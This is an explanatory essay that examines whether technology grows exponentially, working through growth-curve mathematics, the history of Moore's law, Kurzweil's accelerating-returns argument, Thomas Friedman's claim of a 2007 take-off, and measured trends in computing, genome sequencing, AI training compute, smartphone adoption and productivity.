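# Does technology grow exponentially? The claim, its assumptions and how far it can be extrapolated

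## What does it mean to say that technology grows exponentially?

The claim that technology grows exponentially means that some measure of it, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computation that a dollar buys, rises by about the same percentage every year. Engineers noticed this pattern in computer chips in the 1960s. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later extended it to technology in general, and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman has since written that the acceleration took off around 2007. Forecasters extrapolate similar trends for solar panels, genome sequencing and artificial intelligence. Some predict a discontinuity, either a sudden jump in capability or a "singularity" after which change becomes too fast to foresee.

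"Exponential" has an exact meaning in mathematics, but in conversation it often means little more than "very fast". Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double, so the owner does not become rich.

### Four growth curves

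Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the amount added keeps getting larger while the percentage increase stays the same. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exponentially, but its percentage rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. At half the ceiling it passes an inflection point, where the gains per period stop increasing and begin to shrink. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

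All four curves in the table start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year. In the formulas, x₀ is the starting level, r is the starting growth rate, t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. The logistic curve has a ceiling K of 20, and its constant k is 0.105 so that it also starts growing at 10% a year.

| Curve | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
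|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₀(1 + rt) | falls | 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Exponential | x₀e^(rt) | constant | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 403 |
| Logistic | K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−kt)) | falls towards zero | 1 | 1.64 | 2.39 | 6.03 | 15.6 | 19.3 |
| Hyperbolic | x₀ / (1 − rt) | rises | 1 | 2.00 | 10.0 | none (infinite in year 10) | none | none |

These formulas compound continuously, so a 10% rate produces 10.5% growth over a year. The exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 1% after five years, but after sixty years the exponential is about twenty times the logistic.

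An exponential trend has a fixed doubling time, equal to the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate r, or about 0.693/r. At 10% a year, that is just under seven years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a quick estimate.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the quantity is plotted on a logarithmic scale and time on an ordinary one. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, r. On the same chart, linear growth becomes less steep, logistic growth levels off and hyperbolic growth becomes steeper. If both axes are logarithmic, a straight line represents a power law, not an exponential, and people who argue about the singularity have confused the two.

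### Why an exponential has no take-off date

Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", by which he meant the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. A reader objected in the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) that "Exponential curves do not have knees."

If a quantity grows as x₀e^(rt), its value s years later is x₀e^(r(t+s)), which equals e^(rs) times x₀e^(rt). A later stretch of the curve is therefore an earlier stretch multiplied by a constant. At every date, the percentage growth rate is the same, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. The curve also has no inflection point, because the yearly gains always increase.

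The bend that people see in an exponential curve comes from the chart's axis. A chart with an ordinary vertical scale usually runs about as high as its last data point, and an exponential crosses a tenth of that height 3.3 doubling times before the right-hand edge. For a quantity that doubles every two years, that is between six and seven years. A chart that ends in 2000 therefore seems to take off in about 1993, one that ends in 2014 in about 2007, and one that ends in 2026 in about 2019, although the growth rate is the same throughout. *singularity is near* quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson making the same point, that if you plot the curve again five years later, the knee has moved five years too. The post wrongly calls exponentials "scale-free", as a commenter, Keith Duggar, pointed out. They have no special date, but they do have a natural scale, which the doubling time expresses.

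Something outside the curve can still set a threshold. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner leaves when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings (a factor of 128) are enough to cover the rest and kill his fish. When that happens depends on the size of the lake. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and argued from the consequences of growth instead. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, he said, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same doubling from 10 million mattered to far more people. This claim is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence of what people did with the network at each size, which the growth chart does not show.

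A logistic curve does have landmarks. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, takes his knee to be roughly the point where an S-curve starts to fall behind the matching exponential, so the knee would mark the start of a slowdown. It argues that only about a further factor of ten of growth remains by then. This is consistent with the logistic formula, in which the growth rate at a tenth of the ceiling is already a tenth below k, the rate with no ceiling.

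### Four claims under one word

Strictly speaking, a quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a steady percentage per unit of time. The evidence for this is data that stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with similar doubling times early and late in the record. A large total increase is not enough to establish exponential growth, and neither is acceleration. A quantity that grows with the square of time also gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls.

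Someone who says that technology "took off" in a particular year is claiming a trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the break would appear as a corner between two straight lines of different slope, and establishing it takes several years of data on each side. Computer memory is a clear example, though its growth slowed. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post by Rieber and a colleague, quotes a textbook account of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. For 20 years, the capacity of new chips quadrupled every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 a doubling took two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. A take-off claim also conflicts with the strict claim, which requires the same growth rate before and after the date.

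A jump is a change in level. Growth may then continue at its old rate from the new level, in which case there is no trend break. Suppose that a quantity doubles every two years and a new product arrives at 16 times the level that the trend predicted for its date. Sixteen is four doublings, so the jump equals eight years of progress at the old rate. The evidence for a jump is a single advance far above a trend line that earlier data had clearly established.

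"Singularity" has two meanings, which call for different evidence. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces the word to mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity, and credits the writer Vernor Vinge with first using it for runaway machine intelligence. No data could show an infinite growth rate, but they could show doubling times shrinking fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. In the hyperbolic row of the table, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half and the third one and a quarter, and the whole series adds up to ten years. Kurzweil rejects this meaning and expects growth rates to remain finite. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see. A fitted curve cannot confirm a singularity of that kind, because the claim is about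 the limits of human foresight. The evidence would presumably be forecasts that fail at shorter and shorter range.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the essay that Kurzweil was answering, the writer Kelly called the singularity a phantom. He argued that an exponential looks vertical wherever the chart stops, so if Benjamin Franklin had plotted one in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to arrive in 1800. This refutes any singularity inferred from a plain exponential, but not one inferred from hyperbolic growth, whose date is fixed. An observer in year 5 of the table, for example, finds a level of 2, a growth rate of 20% and five years left until the singularity. Kelly also relied on a chart with logarithms on both axes, extended to the present day. Kurzweil had the better argument here, replying that such a line cannot validly be extended into a forecast and that the time axis has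 to be linear.

### From Moore's observation to Kurzweil's law

The original observation was much narrower than the claims later based on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a magazine article about the cheapest way to make integrated circuits. Tuomi reconstructs his reasoning in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). A chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one, until the chip held so many that too many chips came out faulty. The cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore found that this number had roughly doubled every year since the first one-transistor chip of 1959, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, sixteen doublings after 1959.

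Ten years later Moore lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Tuomi points out that he also changed the measure, without saying so, from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. The familiar figure of 18 months was never Moore's. By his account, a colleague at Intel arrived at it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. By the 1990s people were also applying "Moore's law" to processing power and the price of computing. The choice of doubling time matters over long periods, because after forty years a quantity that doubles every year will have grown about 100 million times as much as one that doubles every three years.

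Kurzweil generalised the pattern in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay. His law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He argues that when one technology nears its limits, another takes over. He therefore treats Moore's law as one example of a much older and broader trend.

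*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, derives exponential growth from two assumptions. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Combining these gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially, and so does V. The result depends entirely on the two proportionalities, which he offers as first approximations and does not test one by one.

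Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially. This makes the solution a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. As evidence, he reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year when he was writing. The best-known argument for exponential technology is therefore an argument for superexponential growth. A double exponential still doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil notes that a stronger feedback, dW/dt = W², would do so (the hyperbolic curve in the table), but he sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

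Kurzweil's most quoted forecast is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It assumes only that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth at about 7% a year. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. The phrase "the rate of change is accelerating" doesn't distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, because the yearly gain increases in both, while the percentage growth rate increases only in superexponential growth.

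### The exchange between Tuomi and Kurzweil

Tuomi checked Intel's processors against the strict definition. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is about fourteen doublings in 29 years, or one every two years and a few weeks. But the pace varied within that period. Tuomi found a doubling time of roughly 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 processor and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then rose sharply as Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. He concluded that Moore's law had never been valid.

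Rieber quotes Kurzweil as replying that if Tuomi were right, two of the computers he had used could never have existed. One was the machine he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second. The other was a machine he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion. He said Tuomi was trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)", but Tuomi had not claimed that. In Rieber and her colleague's reading, Tuomi was using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil was using it very loosely. For example, in his 2005 book Kurzweil writes that "every aspect" of information technology is growing exponentially, although he has himself discussed aspects that are not. Processor clock speed, for one, stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

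Kurzweil's two machines show an enormous improvement, 4,000 times the speed at less than a thousandth of the price, but they can't show what shape it took, because a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all pass through any two points. Tuomi's standard is severe, though, since a trend can fail it and still be useful for forecasting. By his own figures, a forecaster in 1971 who assumed a doubling every two years would have overshot the Pentium 4 by only about a quarter after a rise of more than 18,000-fold, which is an excellent forecast for most planning. With the widely quoted 18-month figure, the same forecaster would have been too high by a factor of 35.

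## What is the argument that technology took off around 2007?

Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of the *New York Times*, argues that technology took off around 2007, whereas Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does not single out any year. Friedman titled one chapter of his book *Thank You for Being Late* (2016) "What the Hell Happened in 2007?" Spirituality & Health's *Book Review* (2017) quotes his answer from the book: "One of the greatest leaps forward in history." In talks, he said that people may in time rank 2007 as the greatest technological inflection point since Gutenberg's printing press.

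### Friedman's case

In a January 2017 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Friedman started from Moore's law, which he treats as driving all other technology. To show its power, he cited a calculation by Intel's engineers that if a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle had improved as fast as microchips, it would now reach 300,000 miles an hour, travel 2 million miles on a gallon and cost four cents.

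Most of Friedman's evidence for 2007 is a list of products and companies. Apple unveiled the first iPhone that January. Hadoop, free software that makes many computers work as one, let ordinary companies handle huge data sets, which only Google could do before. GitHub opened and grew into the largest library of open source software. Google released its Android operating system, Amazon launched the Kindle e-book reader, and IBM started work on Watson, the computer that later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Three design students in San Francisco rented out their spare air mattresses and founded Airbnb. Facebook and Twitter spread around the world. Intel put non-silicon materials into its transistors for the first time, a change he credits with allowing Moore's law to continue.

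He also said that sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $10 million in 2005, and that in 2007 the cost fell "like a waterfall". In an earlier talk, published as the Brookings Institution's *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), he said that traffic on AT&T's network grew by 100,000% in the six years after Apple opened its App Store. That is a thousandfold increase, or a doubling about every seven months. AT&T coped by using software to get far more out of its existing hardware.

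Friedman's explanation for why so much happened at the same time starts with the five main parts of a computer: a processor, storage, networking, software and sensors such as a camera. He says all five had been improving exponentially, and in 2007 they "melded together" into the cloud, the computing power and storage that people use over the internet. He prefers to call it a "supernova", because it released so much power to individuals and machines at once. On this account, the parts only had to become good and cheap enough to work together, and none needed a breakthrough of its own.

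Friedman argues that hardly anyone noticed the takeoff because the financial crisis arrived in 2008. He borrows economist Eric Beinhocker's distinction between physical technologies and "social technologies", the rules and institutions people need to get the most out of inventions and to soften their effects. He says recession and political paralysis stalled the social technologies just as the physical ones advanced rapidly. In a column published in Gulf News as *2007 innovations are behind today's events*, he counts the resulting gap among the causes of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election.

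### Teller's graph

The graph illustrating the argument comes from Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory X. In the Brookings talk, Friedman said Teller drew it on a whiteboard. One line rises gently and shows the rate at which people and societies adapt to change. The other shows technology, and is nearly flat in the Middle Ages, begins to climb with Copernicus and Galileo, and rises almost vertically by the time of Moore and Intel. Teller marked a point just after the lines cross and wrote "We are here." He then added a dotted line above the adaptation line to show what societies could achieve by "learning faster and governing smarter".

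Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* objected that nobody had defined technology, its rate of change or human adaptability. Matt Taibbi of *Rolling Stone*, who had drawn attention to the graph first, joked that one version, taken literally, involved time travel.

The missing definitions matter because the crossing point depends on them. Technology and adaptation have no common unit, so whoever draws the graph has to choose how much technology equals how much adaptation. If technology doubles every two years, halving the height of its line, which only changes the unit, delays the crossing by a little over two years. Dividing the height by a thousand delays it by more than twenty years. The lines will cross eventually whatever units are chosen, because an exponential overtakes any straight line.

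It is also unclear what the lines measure. WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* describes both as rates. If the rate of technological change means percentage growth, exponential growth would appear as a horizontal line, which could never overtake an adaptation line that began above it and sloped upwards. In that case, the steep curve would have to represent superexponential growth. If the rate means the absolute gain per year, any exponential growth would produce the curve.

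A better version of the graph could plot how long people take to get around a rule, or how long governments take to write one for a new technology. A researcher could record either across decades. The National's *Thomas Friedman singing the praises of tech evolution* retells one of Friedman's examples. In 2015 the European Commission directed rescuers in the Mediterranean to give priority to migrant boats with a disabled person on board, and Friedman reports that within a week every boat carried someone in a wheelchair. This is a single case, with nothing from before 2007 to compare it with.

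Teller was more careful in his own essay for Google. He argued that people wrongly assume that progress will continue at its current pace, and he made his forecasts conditional on exponential trends continuing. He imagined devices a thousand times more powerful and asked whether software might then summarise long papers or write programs from a plain-language description, both of which language models now do.

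### The argument in six premises

Written out, Friedman's reasoning goes as follows.

| | Premise | Is it measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The power of microchips has doubled about every two years since 1965. | Yes, after a choice between transistor count, speed and price. |
| 2 | Storage, networking, software and sensors have improved in a similar way. | Mostly. Software has no agreed unit. |
| 3 | Around 2007 these parts combined into the cloud. | Partly. The use and price of cloud computing are measurable, but "combined" needs a definition. |
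| 4 | Technology as a whole has changed faster since then than before. | Only after someone chooses a measure of technology as a whole. |
| 5 | Technology now changes faster than people and institutions can adapt. | Not without a common unit for the two. |
| 6 | The 2008 crisis held back the reforms that would have helped people adapt. | Partly. Reforms have dates, but nobody can observe the same years without a crisis. |

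The fourth premise is the take-off itself, a lasting increase in the growth rate of technology as a whole. Chips could have kept doubling, the other parts could have kept pace and the cloud could have appeared in 2007 without such an increase.

### An exponential, a break or a staircase

Friedman describes the change in several inconsistent ways. He explained an exponential to the Carnegie audience by comparing it to merging onto a motorway and going from zero to 60. But a car that accelerates steadily gains the same amount of speed every second, so its speed grows linearly.

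According to The Federalist's *Hitting the Brakes on Thomas Friedman's Age of Accelerations* (2016), he also likes to say that the world has reached "the second half of the chessboard". The phrase comes from the story of an emperor who promises one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after it. The second half begins at the 33rd square, which, like every square on the board, holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. As with Kurzweil's lily pads, the threshold depends on something outside the curve, here the size of the emperor's granary.

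Friedman also compares the change to a moving walkway that suddenly goes from 5 miles an hour to 50 (35 in the Brookings version), which describes a break in the trend. For chips, a tenfold increase in the growth rate would mean doubling about every ten weeks instead of every two years. Yet in the same Carnegie talk he said of the 24-month doubling time, "It's now closer to 30. Never mind." An increase from 24 to 30 months lowers annual growth from 41% to 32%. So by his own figures, the chip progress on which his argument depends slowed down. Technology as a whole may still have sped up, but not because chips improved faster.

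The term "inflection point" is also unhelpful, since an exponential curve has none and growth on an S-curve slows after the inflection point. Friedman presumably means a change to faster growth. The National's mostly favourable review merged the two claims, reporting his belief that technology "shifted up a couple of gears in 2007 and is now growing exponentially". But technology that was already growing exponentially would have kept speeding up without such a shift. The reviewer had doubts about the timing. He recalled admiring an internet guide in 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash, and wondered whether Friedman's book would mark the top of another bubble.

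Friedman also told the consultancy McKinsey in an interview that "technology moves up in steps". One step was the move from mainframes to personal computers. Another came around 2000, when cheap fibre optics, satellites and wireless made connections fast and nearly free. The step around 2007 made complex tasks fast and nearly free too, so that someone could call, direct, pay for and rate a taxi with one touch, and a later step made even that touch unnecessary.

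Progress that comes in steps can still be steady exponential growth. If a step came every seven years and each raised capability about elevenfold, capability would double every two years on average, and the 2007 step would not be unusual. For technology to take off, the steps have to become larger or closer together. Friedman named his steps in the interview but did not say how large they were.

### What happens when technologies combine

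The best reply to these objections is that technologies can make one another more useful. If a service's quality is the product of Friedman's five parts, and each part doubles every two years, the quality doubles about every five months. If earlier services had depended on only one part, the growth rate would rise fivefold when the parts were combined, even though no part improved any faster. That would be a real break in the trend, even if the doubling time for chips lengthened from 24 to 30 months.

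The argument depends on whether gains in the five components multiply each other. If a service is only as good as its worst part, like a powerful phone on a slow network, it improves at the rate of that part, and combining the five doesn't make it improve any faster. Most products probably fall between these extremes. Hadoop and AT&T's software are Friedman's best evidence for multiplication, because in both cases software multiplied what the existing hardware could do. But such a gain may occur only once. If software makes a network ten times more productive and growth then continues at its old rate, the result is a single jump rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

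The way products combine technologies can also explain a cluster of launches without any change in growth rates. The one-touch taxi needs a phone that knows its position, a fast data connection, online payment and a server to match drivers with passengers. It becomes possible when the last of these is good enough. Many other products need the same parts and will tend to appear at about the same time. Steady improvement would therefore produce a burst of new products around 2007 if several of these parts happened to become good enough at about that time.

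Friedman's argument therefore needs evidence of what happened after the burst. *New York Times* reviewer John Micklethwait, in a piece reposted by Relevant Science (2016), noted that Friedman admits productivity had not leapt ahead as technology had, and in effect asks readers to trust that it will. The idea that technologies speed each other up is still popular, though. *Multiple Gutenberg Moments and the Defining Question of Our Age*, an allAfrica commentary from October 2026, describes a set of present-day technologies as "all accelerating one another", again as opinion rather than measurement.

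### How the list arrived at 2007

After Friedman's list, the Carnegie Council's editor added a correction to the transcript, noting that the events had happened "in and around 2007", as Friedman had written in a recent article. In his talks and column, Friedman gives several of them dates other than 2007.

| Event | What he counts for 2007 | Other date that he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | It opens to anyone with an email address | Late 2006 |
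| Twitter | It becomes a separate platform | Created in 2006 |
| Internet use | It passes a billion users | 2006 |
| iPhone | Apple unveils it | The App Store opens a year later |
| Watson | IBM starts the project | It wins *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 |
| Cloud computing | The cloud is "born" | 2008 is the first year on his chart |
| Social networking | Data gets cheaper and transmission faster | The two lines cross in 2008 |

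Friedman was open about some of this. He joked that the lines that cross in 2008 were "close enough for government work", and said that a first entry in 2008 on the cloud chart "means it started in 2007". But his rule for dating changes from one entry to the next. He dates Watson from the start of the project, the iPhone from its unveiling and Twitter from its separation as a company, a year after its creation. Every successful product has several such dates, so choosing freely among them can make events spread over five years seem to fall in one.

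The same material also yields a list for 2006. That year Facebook opened to the public, Twitter began and the internet passed a billion users. In an example from the book that The National repeats, a Sony PlayStation also matched the computing power of a supercomputer that had cost $70 million in 1997. Friedman could fairly reply that 2006 is "around 2007", but more distant years have candidates too. In 1971 Intel introduced its first microprocessor, and nearly everything on the 2007 list depends on microprocessors.

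*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, points to the decades around 1900 as a rival to 2007. Within about 25 years Americans got subways, electric lighting, skyscrapers, aeroplanes, cars and the assembly line. Registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, an average doubling time of 27 months, which is about as fast as Moore's law. Electricity output grew from 2 billion kilowatt hours in 1902 to 69 billion in 1926, doubling in a little under five years. Each of these rates is calculated from only two data points, starting in the early years of a new product, so they don't establish exponential growth any more than Friedman's AT&T figure does. But the vehicle figures show that growth about as fast as Moore's law also happened before the age of computers.

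Friedman told the Carnegie audience that he had "literally stumbled across" 2007 during his research. By the time he spoke in 2016, he already knew which products had succeeded. ITIF's examples show how much that hindsight helps. Fitbit's wearable trackers also date from 2007, but more than a decade later they were in far fewer than half of American homes. In 2009 the research firm Gartner listed technologies it expected to take off soon, including 3D printing, mobile robots and home health monitoring. According to ITIF, none had done so ten years later. A fair test would set rules in advance for which launches count and how to date them, then apply the same rules to all years.

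ITIF goes further and denies that technological change is accelerating at all. Some of its evidence is strong, such as radio's spread from 10% of American households to 68% in the decade after 1925. Gizmodo adds that television rose from 8% to 59% between 1950 and 1954, and that refrigerators went from 8% to about 44% during the Depression. So smartphones and social networks were not the first inventions to spread quickly.

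Other parts of ITIF's case are weaker. It treats the 3.8% annual growth in American patents between 2006 and 2015 as a sign that growth isn't exponential, but steady growth of 3.8% is exponential, with a doubling time of about 18 years. ITIF also cites earlier writers who thought their own age had broken with the past, such as Henry Adams, who saw the great dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900, and the futurist Alvin Toffler in 1970. Their example is a good reason to distrust the feeling that change is unprecedented, but it doesn't refute the claim, because if growth were superexponential, each of them would have been right about his own time.

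### Later versions with AI

Friedman was making a similar argument long before he picked 2007. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Holidays Have Come Early* (2016) quotes a reviewer of the book who says Friedman had been telling readers "for nearly two decades" that technology was outgrowing people's ability to adapt. If that was already true in the late 1990s, the lines on Teller's graph crossed well before 2007.

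He has kept updating the turning point. In March 2023 he published a column on AI titled "Our Promethean Moment", which Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) mocked as the most Friedmanesque he had ever written. In a column carried by the Star Tribune he lists the Promethean eras of the last 600 years: printing, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, nuclear power, personal computing with the internet, and the present. He attributes the present era to a "technology supercycle", a loop of sensing, digitising, processing, learning, sharing and acting that AI increasingly powers. This is his earlier argument about combined components with AI added, but the list has no separate entry for 2007, which he had once compared to Gutenberg. Elsewhere he has called the new epoch the "Polycene", a word coined by the former Microsoft executive Craig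 Mundie, and Newser's *Welcome to Our New Era* quotes him as crediting it to smartphones, computers and constant connectivity.

Friedman makes the largest claim so far in his column of 25 October 2026. According to Shah (2026), in *The Divine Human*, he argues that AI has made humans "godlike as a species", partly because they have built artificial brains "greater" than their own. Shah, a science writer, objects that a human brain owes much of its intelligence to its body, which lets it recognise the smell of rain and coordinate hundreds of muscles. Friedman had used almost the same phrase in January 2017, when he told the Carnegie Council that "we have never been more God-like as a species", but his evidence then was the supernova of 2007.

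## Did any measured trend change around 2007?

If technology took off around 2007, as Friedman argues, some growth rates should have risen near that year. Researchers have kept long records for computing, genome sequencing, energy, AI, the spread of new products and US productivity. Between 2003 and 2011, four of the trends in these records slowed down and three sped up.

### Computing hardware

Processor clock speeds stalled in 2004, which does not support Friedman's argument that technology accelerated around 2007. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book continues the old trend to 2016, based on the chip industry's 2002 forecast, but Rieber and her colleague point out that actual speeds fell well short of it. Manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip, so the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, though by Friedman's own account more slowly than before.

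Most buyers care more about how much computing a dollar buys. Rieber and her colleague assembled inflation-adjusted prices and found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in the early 2010s, with no visible break. Most AI systems are trained on chips called graphics processors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI compared 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar grew 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Their data start too late to show whether that was faster than before 2007.

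Growth in the capacity of memory chips (DRAM) slowed in 1998 and again in 2006, and capacity per dollar also grew more slowly. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply between 1980 and 1990 and has fallen more gradually since.

The cost of hard disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed some disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Companies that had counted on ever cheaper disks struggled to offer services at the prices they had planned. Similarly, DRAM memory prices rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, when demand from AI data centres exceeded supply. It is too early to tell whether this shortage has changed the long-run trend.

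### Genome sequencing

The best support for Friedman's date comes from genome sequencing. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Its chart compares these costs with a hypothetical cost that follows Moore's law. The actual cost suddenly starts to fall much faster in January 2008, when the centres replaced Sanger sequencing, the older chemical method, with "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

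Friedman's figures are fairly accurate. He gives $100 million for 2001, and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a summary of the institute's data, gives $95 million for September of that year. If the cost fell at a constant percentage rate from there to the $3 million of January 2008, it would have passed $12 million in mid-2005, close to his $10 million for that year. His date of 2007 for the "waterfall" is slightly early, because the institute's data up to October 2007 all come from the old method.

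But the cost was already falling quickly. It halved five times in a little over six years, from $95 million to $3 million, or once every 15 months. The January 2008 figure already includes the new machines, so the old method improved somewhat more slowly than that. The cost then fell by about 75% within 2008, to about $750,000, and reached about $500 in 2022. From January 2008 to 2022 it halved every 14 months on average, hardly faster than before. DataHub singles out 2008 to 2012 as the exceptional years, so progress after 2012 must have been slower than that average. An observer in 2012 could reasonably have reported a trend break, but with ten more years of data the change looks more like a jump spread over several years.

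However, DataHub's comparison with Moore's law is wrong. It puts the improvement expected under the law from 2001 to 2022 at 100-fold, but doubling every two years over that period gives about 1,300-fold. Sequencing costs still fell by far more, 190,000-fold.

The new machines also changed what the series measures. NHGRI assumes that Sanger machines must read a genome six times to sequence it reliably, while the second-generation machines with the shortest reads must read it 30 times. The cost of raw sequence therefore fell by a factor up to five times as large as the cost per genome did. But the figures since 2008 are for an easier task, in which the centres match fragments against an existing human genome.

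The series leaves out most data analysis, which is probably where the cloud helped most. It mainly reflects a change of sequencing machines, so it supports Friedman's date better than his explanation.

### Solar panels, batteries and AI training

Solar module prices also fell sharply soon after 2007. Their long-run decline is about 10% a year, but a shortage of purified silicon kept them roughly flat from about 2004 to 2008. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported that modules in 2014 cost about 75% less than at the end of 2009, a decline of 24% a year. Some of that fall was prices returning to their long-run trend after the silicon supply caught up.

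Ziegler and Trancik (2021) estimated that the price of lithium-ion battery cells per unit of energy capacity fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. They fitted a single rate to the whole period, so a modest change around 2007 might not show, but a large one would be hard to miss.

The largest trend break of these years is in the computation used to train AI systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, which raised annual growth from roughly 50% to 300%. The performance per dollar of graphics processors doubled only every two and a half years, so most of the increase must have come from developers spending more on each system.

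Training compute sped up about three years after 2007, the year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use graphics processors for general computing. Deep learning later relied on CUDA, so Friedman's defenders could connect this break to 2007. But that would date the technology from its start rather than from its effects, which is also how IBM's Watson got onto his list.

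### How quickly smartphones spread

Pew Research Center surveys found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 77% in late 2016. These figures can be compared with those from ITIF and Gizmodo for radio and television.

These percentages are hard to compare directly because adoption follows an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle. But on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of owners to non-owners grows exponentially, so its doubling time is a fair measure of speed. For television, the ratio rose about 16-fold, from 8:92 in 1950 to 59:41 in 1954, which means it doubled about once a year. The ratio doubled about every 2.1 years for smartphones and about every 2.4 years for radio.

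Smartphones spread about as fast as radio and half as fast as television. The comparison is slightly biased against smartphones, because one television serves a whole household and most adults want their own phone. But ITIF points out that people today have more money to spend on new gadgets than people did when earlier inventions came out, so adoption should be faster now even if the inventions are no better. Much of radio's spread, for instance, happened during the Depression.

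### The productivity slowdown

No series measures technology as a whole, but economists often use productivity as a substitute. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of total costs, and labour counts workers' skills as well as their hours. For 2025, for example, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. The same release gives these average annual growth rates for private businesses outside farming:

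| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Both measures grew about half as fast from 2007 to 2019 as in the seven years before. At the earlier rate of 1.3% a year, total factor productivity doubles in about 54 years. At the later rate of 0.6%, doubling takes almost 120 years.

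MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) reports estimates of annual TFP growth by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Growth was 1.89% from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% during the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% in the decade after that. Even during the boom, growth was well below the 1920 to 1970 rate.

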